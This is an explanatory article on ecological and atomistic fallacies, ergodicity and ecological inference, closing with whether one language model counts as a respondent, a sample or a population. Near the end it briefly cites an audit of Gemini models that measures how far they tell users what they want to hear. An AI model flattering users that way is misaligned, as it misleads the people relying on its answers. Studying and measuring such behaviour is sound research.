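# Level-of-analysis errors when population constructs are applied to single AI systems

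## The ecological fallacy and its reverse

A level-of-analysis error is a mistaken conclusion about the parts of a whole drawn from measurements of the whole, or about a whole from measurements of its parts. The classic cases concern people and the places they live in, as when a researcher uses figures for countries to make claims about their citizens, or the reverse. Sociologists, epidemiologists and election researchers have argued over such errors for most of a century.

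The same errors can arise with artificial intelligence, because many of the measures that researchers now apply to AI models began as descriptions of populations. A survey scale may be designed to distinguish countries, a personality test to distinguish people, and a score labelled "human" may be the average of a few hundred people. When a researcher applies such a measure to a single model, it is not obvious what the result describes. The problem is easier to see in the older cases, where both the groups and their members are easy to identify.

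The unit of analysis is the kind of thing a score describes, such as a person, a country or a model. Researchers can use the same questionnaires to study several units, since each person's answers describe that person and the national average describes the country. A construct is an attribute, such as individualism or intelligence, that researchers infer from several measurements rather than observe directly. An aggregate is a figure for a group, such as a mean or a percentage, computed from figures for its members. Some aggregates, such as average income, correspond to an attribute of each member, but others, such as income inequality, describe only the group.

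The ecological fallacy is inferring, without justification, that what is true of groups is true of their members. ("Ecological" is an old statistical term for data on areas or groups.) *Appendix F*, a textbook appendix on the subject, distinguishes an easy form from a harder one. In the easy form, someone attributes a group's characteristic to a member, for example by concluding that Sally likes Star Wars because most people do. In the harder form, someone finds that two things are correlated across groups and assumes that they are correlated across individuals.

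### Robinson's census figures

The standard demonstration of the harder form is the sociologist W. S. Robinson's 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, which used 1930 US census data on literacy and birthplace for some 97 million people aged ten and over. Among the foreign-born, 9.9 percent were illiterate, compared with 3.1 percent of the native-born. A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to +1. Across individuals, the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was +0.12. When Robinson instead correlated each state's percentage of foreign-born residents with its percentage of illiterates, the result was −0.53. States with a larger share of immigrants tended to have lower illiteracy rates, even though immigrants were more likely to be illiterate. In 2011, Manfred te Grotenhuis, Rob Eisinga and S. V. Subramanian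 found that Robinson had used the wrong state data and corrected the state-level figure to −0.46, which is still negative.

The usual explanation for the flipped sign, which Pollet, Tybur and colleagues give in *What Can Cross-cultural Correlations Teach Us About Human Nature?*, is that immigrants tended to settle in states where literacy was already high, perhaps because those states offered better work. Their arrival lowered the state's average a little, but it stayed above the average of states with few immigrants. Pollet and colleagues also simulated 11 states of 400 inhabitants to show that such a pattern of settlement is enough to flip the sign. Every immigrant got a random literacy score between 0 and 100, whatever the state. Locals scored higher, and by a wider margin where immigrants were more numerous. Average literacy across the simulated states therefore rose with the share of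 immigrants, even though immigrants scored lower than locals in every state.

Robinson's own account is more general. A census table for one state has four cells: literate immigrants, illiterate immigrants, literate natives, and illiterate natives. The individual correlation depends on the counts in these cells, but the ecological correlation uses only the totals in the margins, and many different counts produce the same totals. If 10 percent of a state's residents are immigrants and 5 percent are illiterate, the illiterate residents could all be natives or all be immigrants.

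Even when individual and group correlations have the same sign, their sizes can differ greatly. For the correlation between being Black and being illiterate, Robinson got 0.20 across individuals, 0.77 across states and 0.95 across the Census Bureau's nine divisions. All three calculations cover the same people and differ only in how they are grouped. Merging areas averages out the differences among the people within them, and the averages that remain are more strongly correlated. Robinson concluded that group correlations cannot validly stand in for individual ones, though he allowed that the two could coincide under conditions he thought rare in real data.

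Correlations across nations can differ in sign or size from correlations across individuals. Religiosity and life satisfaction correlate at −0.50 across nations, but meta-analyses of individuals find a positive correlation. *Mind the level* noted this in 2014 in criticising two studies that had used national averages to test theories about individuals. Pollet and colleagues describe a case in which the national correlation is much stronger. National averages of extraversion correlate at −0.59 with the prevalence of parasites, while individuals' extraversion correlates at only −0.06 with how prone to infection they think they are. Perceived proneness to infection is a rough stand-in for parasite prevalence, so part of that gap may come from the change of measure.

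The sociologist Hanan Selvin coined the phrase "ecological fallacy", which Robinson never used, in a 1958 critique of Émile Durkheim's research on suicide (McSweeney, 2013, *Fashion founded on a flaw*). Durkheim had pointed to the higher suicide rates of mainly Protestant districts. Those rates cannot by themselves show that Protestants killed themselves more often, since the deaths might have occurred among the Catholic minority. Scholars still dispute whether Durkheim inferred individual behavior from the district rates. The warning is older than the phrase. Gelman (2011), in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics*, quotes Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer, who trace it to a 1939 article by the psychologist E. L. Thorndike.

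### Nine people in three countries

A small invented example shows how figures for groups and for individuals can differ. Three countries have three people each, and every person has two scores, such as X for trust in strangers and Y for giving to charity.

| Country | People (X, Y) | Country mean | Between-country products | Within-country products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 3), (2, 2), (3, 1) | (2, 2) | 3 × (−3)(−3) = 27 | −1 + 0 − 1 = −2 |
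| 2 | (4, 6), (5, 5), (6, 4) | (5, 5) | 3 × (0)(0) = 0 | −1 + 0 − 1 = −2 |
| 3 | (7, 9), (8, 8), (9, 7) | (8, 8) | 3 × (3)(3) = 27 | −1 + 0 − 1 = −2 |
| All | nine people | (5, 5) | 54 | −6 |

Within each country, more trusting people give less, and the points fall on a straight line, so the correlation is −1. The three country means lie on a rising straight line, so the correlation across countries is +1. Over all nine people, ignoring borders, the correlation is 0.8, and all of these figures are correct.

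The last two columns of the table show how they fit together. A person's distance from the overall mean is the country's distance from the overall mean plus the person's distance from the country's mean. The person at (1, 3) is 4 below the overall mean on X, 3 because the country is low and 1 because the person is low for the country. On Y, the same person is 2 below, because the country is 3 below and the person is 1 above the country's mean. Covariance, the quantity underlying a correlation, is the average across everyone of each person's X distance multiplied by their Y distance. When these products are added up, the terms that mix a country's distance with a person's cancel, because the distances within each country sum to zero. This leaves a between-country part of 54 and a within-country part of −6, for a total of 48.

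To turn 48 into a correlation, divide it by the spread of the scores. The squared distances from the overall mean add up to 60 for X and to 60 for Y, and 48/60 = 0.8. The 60 splits in the same way, into 54 between countries and 6 within them. So 90 percent of the spread lies between countries and 10 percent within, and the overall correlation is the weighted sum 0.9 × (+1) + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. Robinson gave the general rule, which after rearrangement reads:

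r = η<sub>X</sub> η<sub>Y</sub> r<sub>between</sub> + √(1 − η<sub>X</sub>²) √(1 − η<sub>Y</sub>²) r<sub>within</sub>

Here η<sub>X</sub>² is the share of the variance in X that lies between groups, and η<sub>Y</sub>² is the same share for Y.

Someone who has only the country means knows only r<sub>between</sub> in the equation. If the people inside each country were rearranged so that trust and giving rose together, the country means would not change, but the correlation over all nine people would go from 0.8 to 1. The weights can affect the overall correlation far more. If only 5 percent of the spread lay between countries, with the same correlations of +1 across them and −1 inside them, the overall correlation would be 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9, while the country means would still show a perfect +1. *Bats, bugs, and babies*, a 2025 critique of a study that relied on county data to explain infant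 mortality, includes an invented table with a correlation of 0.998 across group means and −0.07 across the individuals in the groups.

### The atomistic fallacy

The atomistic fallacy is the reverse error of inferring what is true of a group from what is true of its individual members. A researcher who had studied only the citizens of country 1 would find that trusting people give less, but would be wrong to conclude that trusting countries give less, as the country means show. Epidemiologists give a similar example with income. Even if richer people within a country die less often of heart disease, richer countries may well have more such deaths than poorer ones.

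There may not even be a single individual-level pattern to generalize to countries. Meat consumption rises with national wealth across countries. But according to figures that Pollet and colleagues collected, the richest fifth of households in Britain ate slightly less meat per head than the poorest fifth (986 grams against 1,029), while in Gabon people with higher incomes ate more bushmeat. A study of households in either country would be a poor guide to the other, let alone to differences among nations.

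Robinson's paper gave many researchers the impression that individual-level data are always the safe choice. In 2009, Subramanian and three colleagues re-examined data from the 1930 census. Harvard Medical School reported that they did not dispute Robinson's calculations but objected to relying on individual-level data alone. The objection is fair, because a person's chance of learning to read depends partly on the schools in their state, and data that omit each person's state cannot show that effect.

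### Structure error and level error

In 2002, the cross-cultural psychologists Fons van de Vijver and Ype Poortinga named two errors that people can make when they move a measure from one level to another. McSweeney adopts their terms. A structure error is using a construct at a level where it does not exist or means something else. A level error is assigning a group's score to one of its members.

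McSweeney illustrates the error with a hung jury, an example borrowed from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The jury as a body is undecided because its members have each decided and disagree. "Undecided" means that the votes do not agree when it describes the jury, but that a person cannot choose when it describes a juror, so calling the members of a hung jury undecided is a structure error.

The same jury can illustrate a level error. Suppose that six of the twelve jurors vote to convict, and count a vote to convict as 1 and a vote to acquit as 0. The jury's average is 0.5. A vote to convict means the same thing in the average as in a single ballot, so the construct applies at both levels, but the average score describes no individual juror, because each juror's score is either 0 or 1. Van de Vijver (2015), in *Cross-Cultural Research Methods in Psychology*, makes the point more bluntly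 with the example of pregnancy. Some proportion of women in each country are pregnant, and that proportion applies to no individual woman.

Group averages can mislead even when used only for rough guesses about individual members. Suppose 80 percent of people in one group score 40 and the rest score 95, for a mean of 51, while in another group half score 45 and half score 55, for a mean of 50. If one person is drawn at random from each group, the person from the group with the higher mean will have the lower score four times out of five.

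Structure errors are harder to catch because the numbers at both levels can look alike. *Multilevel analysis of individuals and cultures* (Van de Vijver, van Hemert and Poortinga, 2008) describes an experiment in which Iranian students did better than Dutch students at reacting to Arabic letters, while Dutch students did better with simple figures. That pattern would make no sense if both tasks measured reaction speed. The experimenters attributed it to familiarity. Students from the same country were about equally used to the symbols, so differences among them probably did reflect speed. But the two countries differed a good deal in what their students were used to seeing, so the test measured familiarity when it was used to compare them.

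Van de Vijver and colleagues point out that both errors can be made when inferring from individuals to groups as well as from groups to individuals, which makes four kinds in all. The two errors need different remedies. Better data will correct a level error, as when we learn a juror's view by asking the juror. More data won't correct the other error, which applies a property at a level where it doesn't exist, such as describing a single juror as hung.

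### Simpson's paradox, division and composition

Simpson's paradox is a pattern in data in which pooling groups weakens or reverses a relationship that holds within every group. The nine people are an example, with a correlation of −1 within each country and +0.8 overall. Both correlations describe people, so the unit of analysis stays the same, and the pattern exists whether or not anyone draws an inference from it. The ecological fallacy requires someone to draw an inference about one unit of analysis from data about another.

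Pollet and colleagues class Simpson's paradox as a specific form of the ecological fallacy. The two often occur together, but Robinson's figures show that the ecological fallacy can arise without Simpson's paradox. The correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was positive across all individuals and negative across areas. By the equation above, the average correlation within areas must also have been positive. Pooling the individuals therefore did not reverse the sign, which changed only when areas replaced individuals as the unit of analysis.

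American elections show the same reversal. In 2004 George W. Bush carried the fifteen poorest states, but he won 62 percent of voters with incomes over $200,000 and only 36 percent of those with $15,000 or less. This contrast is better classed as an ecological reversal than as Simpson's paradox, where Pollet and colleagues list it, because it compares states with individual voters.

The ecological fallacy and its reverse resemble two older fallacies in logic. The fallacy of division assumes that what is true of a whole is true of its parts, and the fallacy of composition assumes the converse. McSweeney treats "division" as another name for the ecological fallacy and traces it to Aristotle. The two do overlap for single characteristics, as when someone infers from a hung jury that each juror is undecided. But division and composition apply to any whole and any property, without involving statistics,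 and neither describes Robinson's case. A correlation across states is not a property of any one state, so assuming that it holds among residents is different from attributing a state's property to its residents. The mistake concerns how two variables are related, and detecting it requires data on the residents themselves.

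## When an inference from one level to another is valid

Many inferences from groups to individuals are sound. Insurers price a driver's policy from the accident records of other drivers, and doctors prescribe a drug because it helped the patients in a trial. Five conditions can justify such an inference. They support different conclusions, so a researcher may have good grounds for one and none for another.

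### Random membership

Suppose that 70 percent of a group hold some view. If a researcher picks one member at random, the probability that this person holds the view is 0.7. Formally, if x<sub>i</sub> is 1 for each of the N members who holds the view and 0 for each who doesn't, then

P(a random member holds the view) = (x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> + … + x<sub>N</sub>) / N

This is true however much the members differ, because 0.7 is the probability of drawing a member who holds the view. Each member either holds it or does not, and the probability reflects the researcher's ignorance of which member was drawn.

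If 70 percent of a country's citizens hold a view, a citizen picked at random has a 70 percent chance of holding it. That figure is a poor guide to what a citizen thinks if the researcher met them at a rally against the view, because they were not picked at random. It also gives no probability for anyone or anything outside the group, such as a tourist or a chatbot that answers the same survey question. The claim that the chatbot will resemble the citizens because it learned from their writing needs its own evidence.

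Even when an individual belongs to the population, readers can easily mistake a proportion of people for a proportion of time. Hamaker and Hoekstra (2025), in *Ecological fallacy*, note that if 20 percent of adults are smokers, it doesn't follow that an adult smokes 20 percent of the time. They also imagine a survey in which 1 percent of teenagers report a panic attack in the past two weeks. A teenager drawn at random has a 0.01 probability of having reported an attack, but it would be wrong to say that every teenager has a 0.01 probability of an attack in any two weeks, since a few may have attacks often and most may never have one.

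### Homogeneity

An inference from a group's average to a particular member's actual score is valid only if x<sub>i</sub> equals the group mean for every member i, or equivalently, if the variance within the group is zero. The votes of a unanimous jury meet this condition.

Most groups are somewhere in between, and the standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from the mean, shows how well the mean describes individual members. In any distribution, at least three quarters of the members lie within two standard deviations of the mean. If the mean is 50, that range is 46 to 54 for a standard deviation of 2, and 10 to 90 for a standard deviation of 20.

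Members of a population can be alike in one respect and differ in another, so an inference from the population to a member depends on whether members are alike in the respect it concerns. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, give an example based on a 1993 study of schoolchildren. Most children did better after putting in more effort, and then felt more in control. Some responded to that feeling by working even harder, while others relaxed and did less. The average effect of feeling in control on effort could therefore be near zero, which would describe neither group.

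Causes can differ between people in the same way. Lundh (2023), in *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science*, discusses an example from the psychologist John Richters, a correlation of 0.34 between marital discord and antisocial behavior. Discord might cause antisocial behavior, antisocial behavior might cause discord, or a third factor might cause both. Richters objects to the usual search for one correct explanation because different explanations may be correct for different people. The correlation would then combine several processes and might not reflect any one of them.

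### Isomorphism

Using the same construct for countries and for people requires isomorphism, meaning that the items of a scale are related to each other in the same way at both levels. Researchers usually test for this with multilevel factor analysis. Ordinary factor analysis models the correlations among many items as the result of a few underlying attributes, called factors. An item's loading measures how strongly it is related to a factor. If a single factor accounts for the correlations, the covariance of any two items is the product of their loadings.

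The multilevel version first splits the covariances into a part between groups and a part within groups, as in the example of the nine people in three countries. It then fits a factor model to each part. Isomorphism in the strict sense requires the same number of factors in both models and, for every item k,

λ<sub>k</sub>(between) = c × λ<sub>k</sub>(within)

where λ<sub>k</sub> is the item's loading and c is a constant that is the same for all the items of a factor. The constant is there because countries may differ more or less than people do.

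In an invented example, three questions about trust have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 among people within countries and 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 among countries. Researchers often compare two such lists with Tucker's congruence coefficient. It equals the sum of the products of each question's two loadings, divided by the square root of the product of the two lists' sums of squares. Here it is 1.64 / √(1.49 × 1.81), or 0.999, and researchers commonly treat anything above about 0.95 as a match. If the third question had a loading of −0.6 among countries, the coefficient would drop to 0.56, and "trust" would not mean the same thing at the two levels.

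The reaction-time experiment with Iranian and Dutch students shows how an inference from one level to another can fail. Scores on the two tasks should rise together among students of one country, but the country with the higher average on one task had the lower average on the other.

Isomorphism can also fail between variation across people and variation within one person over time. The five-factor model of personality comes from studies of how people differ from one another. Lundh describes work in which Peter Molenaar and Cynthia Campbell analyzed each person's many repeated answers to a five-factor questionnaire. They found two, three or four factors, depending on the person, and the items also grouped differently from person to person.

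The test is demanding because each country counts as only one observation in the between-country part. A survey of 50,000 people in 20 countries gives only 20 data points there, and a survey of one country gives no variation between countries. Passing the test justifies using the same name for the construct at both levels. It does not justify giving a member the group's score, or assuming that the construct's relationship with another construct is the same at both levels. In the example of the nine people, trust and giving could each be perfectly isomorphic and still have a correlation of +1 across countries and −1 within them.

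### Ergodicity

The fourth condition concerns inferences from many people at one time to one person over time. A process is ergodic if the two give the same results. For any person i and any statistic f, such as a score or the product of two scores,

average of f over time for person i = average of f over all people at one time

provided that there are enough occasions and enough people. Means, variances and correlations then all match.

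Fair coins meet the condition. Tossing 10,000 of them once gives about half heads, and so does tossing one of them 10,000 times. If half the coins have two heads and the other half have two tails, a single toss of all the coins still gives 50 percent heads, but no coin comes up heads half the time. Coins that all wear down in the same way, until they favor tails, also fail the condition. Even though they are alike, a count of all the coins on one day will not match any coin's record over the years.

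These two failures correspond to the two parts of the condition, which the psychologist Molenaar brought from physics into psychology in a 2004 manifesto. Molenaar (2015), in *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches*, states both parts for normally distributed processes. First, the process must be stable, with a constant mean and no cycles, and any dependence between two observations must be determined only by the time between them. Second, every person must follow exactly the same model. For a factor model, this means the same number of factors, the same loadings, the same error variances and the same correlations among factors.

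Almost no psychological process can be expected to meet the conditions of stability and sameness. Learning fails the stability condition because people get better with practice. A process can fail the sameness condition even if everyone reacts in the same way. In an example from Hamaker and Schuurman, a drink makes everyone less anxious by the same amount. Yet in a survey on a single evening, the people who drank more are more anxious, because people who are generally anxious also generally drink more.

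Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, measured how far real data depart from ergodicity. They took data from six earlier studies of between 63 and 535 people, in the United States and the Netherlands, which had recorded each person's moods or heart rhythms dozens or hundreds of times. Such data form a table with a column for each person and a row for each occasion. A correlation calculated down a column describes one person over time, and a correlation calculated along a row describes many people at once. Fisher and colleagues calculated both for nine pairs of variables, including these five:

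| Pair of variables | Across people: average (spread) | Within a person: average (spread) |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | 0.75 (0.07) | 0.47 (0.23) |
| Depressed mood and worry | 0.71 (0.08) | 0.40 (0.22) |
| Fear and avoidance | 0.46 (0.11) | 0.23 (0.23) |
| Heart rate and its variation with breathing | −0.39 (0.08) | −0.35 (0.22) |
| Positive and negative feelings, depressed patients | −0.26 (0.07) | −0.33 (0.28) |

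The spread is the standard deviation of the correlations. By the researchers' count, the averages agreed for four of the nine pairs and disagreed for five. Individuals varied widely around those averages. The correlation between depressed mood and worry was 0.89 in one person and −0.11 in another.

Over the nine pairs, the spread of correlations was 2.1 to 4 times larger within people than across them. This is the source of the often repeated and easily misunderstood finding that individuals vary up to four times as much as groups. The ratio compares the spread of different people's correlations with the spread of the same group's correlations on different occasions, not how much a person changes with how much people differ. The group's correlations would be close together in any case, because each one pools dozens of people, mostly the same ones each time. The study also reports ratios of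 up to 13 for the scores themselves. Ellen Hamaker and Oisín Ryan objected in 2019 that the group figure in those ratios is the spread of group averages, which shrinks as the sample grows.

A better comparison is with the spread expected by chance. The people in the sample on mood and worry gave about 130 answers each. If they had all had the same underlying correlation of 0.40, chance would have produced a spread of about 0.07. The actual spread was 0.22, and it was still 0.21 after Fisher and colleagues removed the influence of each answer on the next. So these people did differ, though "four times" is a poor measure of how much, and the process was not ergodic.

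### Additivity

A group's total can be inferred from its members' figures when it is the sum of those figures, T = x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> + … + x<sub>N</sub>. For example, the electricity that a town's homes use is the sum of what each home uses. Expected counts also add up this way. If p<sub>i</sub> is each member's probability of doing something, the expected number who do it is p<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub> + … + p<sub>N</sub>. Among 1,000 teenagers with an average probability of 0.01 of having a panic attack, the expected number who have one is 10, whether each teenager has a probability of 0.01 or ten are certain to have an attack and the rest have no risk.

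The expected count is correct even if the members' outcomes are related, but the range of likely counts can change. Suppose that each of 100 employees has a 0.1 chance of missing work tomorrow, so the expected number of absences is 10. If the employees fall ill independently, the actual number will usually be between 4 and 16. If they all take the same train and miss work only when it breaks down, which happens one day in ten, the number will be either 0 or 100.

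Additivity fails for figures that are not sums, such as income inequality. It also fails when what happens to one member depends on what the others do. One person who stands up at a concert gets a better view, but if everyone stands up, hardly anyone sees better. Adding up the gains of people who stood up alone would therefore greatly overstate the gain when everyone stands.

### Bounds that need no assumptions

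When none of these conditions is certain to hold, group figures can still rule some things out. The sociologists Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis showed how in 1953. Suppose that 60 percent of a country's people support a policy and 80 percent live in cities. Let b be the share of city dwellers who support it and r the share of rural people. Then

0.8b + 0.2r = 0.6, so b = (0.6 − 0.2r) / 0.8

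If every rural person supports the policy, r is 1 and b is 0.5. If none does, r is 0 and b is 0.75. Urban support must therefore be between 50 and 75 percent. This inference requires only that both percentages are accurate and cover the same people, so it needs no theory of how people form opinions. In general, if a share s of the population supports the policy and a share u is urban, b is at least (s + u − 1)/u and at most s/u, and always between 0 and 1.

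The method is much less informative about small groups. In this example rural support could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

Figures for smaller areas can narrow the bounds. Suppose the country consists of two regions of equal size. The first is wholly urban, with 90 percent support, and the second is 60 percent urban, with 30 percent support. The national totals are the same as before. But urban support is exactly 90 percent in the first region and at most 50 percent in the second, so national urban support must be between 56 and 75 percent.

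### King's ecological inference

Bounds are often too wide to be useful, and researchers who want a single estimate must make an assumption. In 1953 the statistician Leo Goodman proposed assuming that urban support is the same in every region, and that the same is true of rural support. A straight line through the regional figures then gives both levels of support. For the two regions above, the line gives urban support of 90 percent and rural support of minus 60 percent. The rural figure is impossible, and the urban one is well outside the bounds.

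The political scientist Gary King combined the two approaches in 1997. In his method, each region has its own urban and rural support, and the region's totals restrict that pair of numbers to a line, as in the equation above. King then assumes that the pairs from all the regions come from one bell-shaped distribution, cut off at 0 and 100 percent. The areas where many regions' lines bunch together indicate where on each line the true pair probably lies. The estimates always fall within the bounds and come with a measure of uncertainty.

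The method's basic version assumes that the pairs form a single cluster, that regions do not influence their neighbors, and that support within each group is unrelated to how urban the region is. The last assumption is the most troublesome. If people in big cities like the policy more than people in the towns of rural regions do, the estimates can be very wrong, and the error may not be detectable from the totals.

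*Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (Jiang, King and colleagues, 2019) later relaxed that assumption. It lets a group's behavior vary linearly with the group's share of the local population, and calculates tighter bounds instead of a single estimate. The researchers tested the method on 8,430 datasets for which they knew the true answer. According to a summary by Poliscidata, a site for teaching political science, 88 percent of the real datasets met the researchers' rule for using the new bounds. In those, the bounds were on average about 44 percent narrower than Duncan and Davis's and contained the truth about 99 percent of the time.

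In *Ignoramus Ignorabimus On Uncertainty in Ecological Inference*, Elff and colleagues (2008) ran a similar check on New Zealand's 1996 election, in which voters could split their two votes between parties. The true share of split votes fell inside their 95 percent intervals in 95.5 percent of districts. Ecological inference can evidently work, but these successes are all in estimating rates for groups within a population, and none of the methods recovers how a particular person voted.

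### Firebaugh's rule

Bounds and King's method estimate percentages. For the effect of one variable on another, the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh gave a rule in 1978. Group data give the right individual effect if the group's average on X makes no difference to a person's Y once that person's own X is taken into account. Write the score of person i in group j as

Y<sub>ij</sub> = a + bX<sub>ij</sub> + cX̄<sub>j</sub> + e<sub>ij</sub>

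where X̄<sub>j</sub> is the group's average, b is the individual effect, c is the effect of the group's average and e<sub>ij</sub> is everything else, which must be unrelated to X. Averaging over the members of each group gives

Ȳ<sub>j</sub> = a + (b + c)X̄<sub>j</sub> + ē<sub>j</sub>

A researcher who has only group averages therefore estimates b + c, which equals b only if c is zero.

Heating bills would satisfy the rule if each extra degree on a thermostat added $5 to a household's monthly bill, whatever the neighbors did, and the towns were otherwise alike. A town whose thermostats were one degree higher on average would then have bills $5 higher on average. The scores of the nine people in three countries don't satisfy the rule. They fit the equation exactly with a = 0, b = −1 and c = 2, so the slope across countries is +1 although the individual effect is −1. Robinson's literacy figures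 don't satisfy it either, because immigrants settled in states where literacy was already high.

The rule applies to slopes but not to correlations, because averaging strengthens correlations even when c is zero. Group averages alone can't show whether c is zero, so a researcher needs some individual data, or a good reason to believe that the group's average neither affects the outcome itself nor tracks something else that does.

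### Whether non-ergodicity rules out group data

Some psychologists draw a much harsher conclusion. Molenaar holds that when either part of the ergodicity condition fails, no lawful relation exists between the structure of differences among people and the structure of change within a person. Speelman and McGann (2020), in *Statements About the Pervasiveness of Behavior Require Data*, extend this to ordinary experiments, arguing that averages provide very little evidence about any individual because people are not interchangeable and change over time. They made up several sets of test results for 50 people, each with an average gain of 57.36 points. Everyone improved in one set, while six people got worse in another. Both gains were highly significant by the usual statistical test, and reporting only the average would not distinguish the two sets.

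Taken strictly, this would stop a doctor from using a drug trial to treat a patient. *A Behavioural Science of the Individual?*, a chapter of an online textbook, calls a refusal to reason from samples to particular cases "an unsatisfactory solution". In 2019, Adolf and Fried replied to Fisher and colleagues in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability* that the strict view is mistaken, because ergodicity guarantees that group results carry over to individuals, but they can also carry over without it. For example, they may carry over when people differ only in ways that a researcher can measure and adjust for, such as age. A randomized trial also balances unmeasured differences, so it can show the drug's effect on the average person, if that effect is stable over time.

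That reply is right, but it doesn't answer the whole objection. Suppose that 60 percent of patients recover with a drug and 40 percent with a placebo. For a patient drawn from the same population, taking the drug raises the probability of recovery from 0.4 to 0.6, which is a good reason to take it. But the trial doesn't show how many patients the drug helps. By Duncan and Davis's reasoning, the share who recover only if they get the drug could be anywhere from 20 to 60 percent. If it is 60 percent, the other 40 percent would recover only without the drug.

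Group data can support a probability without supporting any claim about the mechanism inside a person. For example, 1 percent of teenagers in a survey might report a panic attack in the past two weeks. The figure would be the same whether every teenager has a 0.01 chance of an attack in any two weeks, or 1 percent have attacks all the time and the rest never do. A teenager who has just had an attack has a 0.01 chance of another in the next two weeks in the first case and a chance of 1 in the second. The figure is equally good in both cases for predicting how many teenagers will need help next month.

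Lundh accepts population research for questions about how common something is, but objects to using it to answer questions about how a person works. Typing is a standard example. Fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, so an employer can reasonably expect the faster of two applicants to be more accurate. But either applicant will make more mistakes when typing faster than usual.

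## Whether one model counts as a person, a sample or a population

A language model can look like either an individual or a group. It writes text one piece at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next piece and usually picking one at random according to those probabilities, so it can answer the same question differently on different runs. If a researcher asks a model a yes-or-no question a thousand times, the percentage of yes answers looks just like the result of a survey of a thousand people. The meaning of that percentage depends on whether the model counts as one respondent, a source of many simulated respondents, or a set of copies.

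### Three readings

On the simplest reading, a model is one respondent, because all its answers come from a single set of parameters, the numbers set in training. The objection is that a model lacks the consistency that makes a person's answer worth recording. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, describes models that agreed with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". In another case, many of a model's moral preferences reversed when researchers relabeled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". A score therefore describes a model together with its settings and its prompt, the text it receives. Lin concludes that models are neither individual participants nor populations of varying individuals. But a model can be one unit without being much like a person, just as a thermometer whose reading depends on how someone holds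 it is unreliable but still one thermometer.

On another reading, a model is a source of many simulated respondents. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) proposed this idea in *Out of One, Many* and called the result a "silicon sample". They argued that a model contains many distributions of answers because it learns from text by many people, and that describing a kind of person in the prompt, such as a strong Republican, selects the distribution for that kind of person. This reading is supported by the fact that the same model answers differently under different descriptions, often in the ways that real groups differ. But all the simulated people share one set of parameters, and so share the same knowledge and mistakes. According to Lin's review, simulated people behaved like real ones in a bargaining game but failed to reproduce the wisdom of crowds, in which the average of many guesses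 is better than most single guesses. That effect requires independent errors, and the simulated people made the same ones.

The last reading treats the model as a population, because a company may run thousands of copies in separate conversations at once, and their combined behavior can affect a society as a population's does. If a model has a 0.6 probability of answering yes, a thousand copies that answer once each should give about 600 yeses, because expected counts add up. But the copies are identical, so if the company sets the model to always give its most probable answer, all thousand will say yes, although the underlying probability is still 0.6. No comparable setting could move a country from 60 percent to unanimity. This reading is useful for predicting how many answers of each kind users will receive, but the number of copies doesn't measure how many different views there are.

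### Many answers, one unit

Repeated answers from one model to the same prompt show within-unit variation, the differences among observations of a single unit. More answers give a better estimate of how that model responds to that prompt. If the true probability of a yes is 0.6, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.05 with 100 answers and 0.005 with 10,000. Neither set shows how models differ, because the number of models is still one. In the same way, 10,000 blood pressure readings from one patient don't show how patients differ.

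Collecting more answers from a model doesn't bring them closer to people's answers. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), repeated runs of the same model with the same prompt gave nearly identical distributions, so the gap between those distributions and the human one was not sampling error.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes the unit of observation, a single response, from the experimental unit, the smallest thing a researcher samples or manipulates independently. The experimental unit is the model in a comparison of models, and the prompt in a study of how wording affects one model. Treating each response as a separate participant is pseudoreplication, the error of counting repeated measurements as independent cases. Lin advises researchers who test fewer than about five models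 to describe those models and not to generalize to others.

Survey statisticians have a formula for the cost of this error. If N answers come in clusters of m, and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same cluster, then

effective number of answers = N / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the number of independent responses they are worth. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits the design effect to the statistician Leslie Kish. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how far Google's Gemini models tell users what they want to hear, applies it to 8,830 responses to 350 prompts, or about 25 per prompt. The correlation between responses to the same prompt (ρ) is 0.171, which gives a design effect of 5.15. The responses are therefore worth only about 1,716 independent ones, and the reported margins of error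 were about 2.3 times too narrow. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids the problem by counting a prompt, its paraphrases and all the responses to them as one unit.

### Disagreement and inconsistency

Suppose 60 percent of a country's people always answer yes to a question and 40 percent always answer no, while a model answers yes to the same question in 60 percent of its samples. The two distributions match, but the people disagree with one another, whereas the model is inconsistent.

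Asking the same question again tells the two apart. Researchers could go back to every citizen, and could put the question to the model in many pairs of new conversations. They would get these results:

| Two answers | Country | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Yes both times | 60% | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% |
| No both times | 40% | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% |
| One yes and one no | 0% | 48% |

When asked again, every citizen who said yes says yes a second time, but the model follows a yes with another yes only 60 percent of the time. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the variance of the answers is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in both cases. This variance is entirely between units in the country and entirely within one unit in the model. The citizens are like the coins with two heads or two tails in the discussion of ergodicity, and the model is like a single coin that favors heads.

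Real people are less consistent than these citizens. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) includes data on 2,057 people who answered the same 49 questions on two occasions. Leaving aside differences between the questions' averages, about 61 percent of the variance was stable. Of that, 6 percentage points came from some people giving higher answers overall, and 55 from people's lasting views on particular questions. The remaining 39 percent was inconsistency. A real country is therefore a mixture of the two columns in the table, and a single round of questions can't show the proportions.

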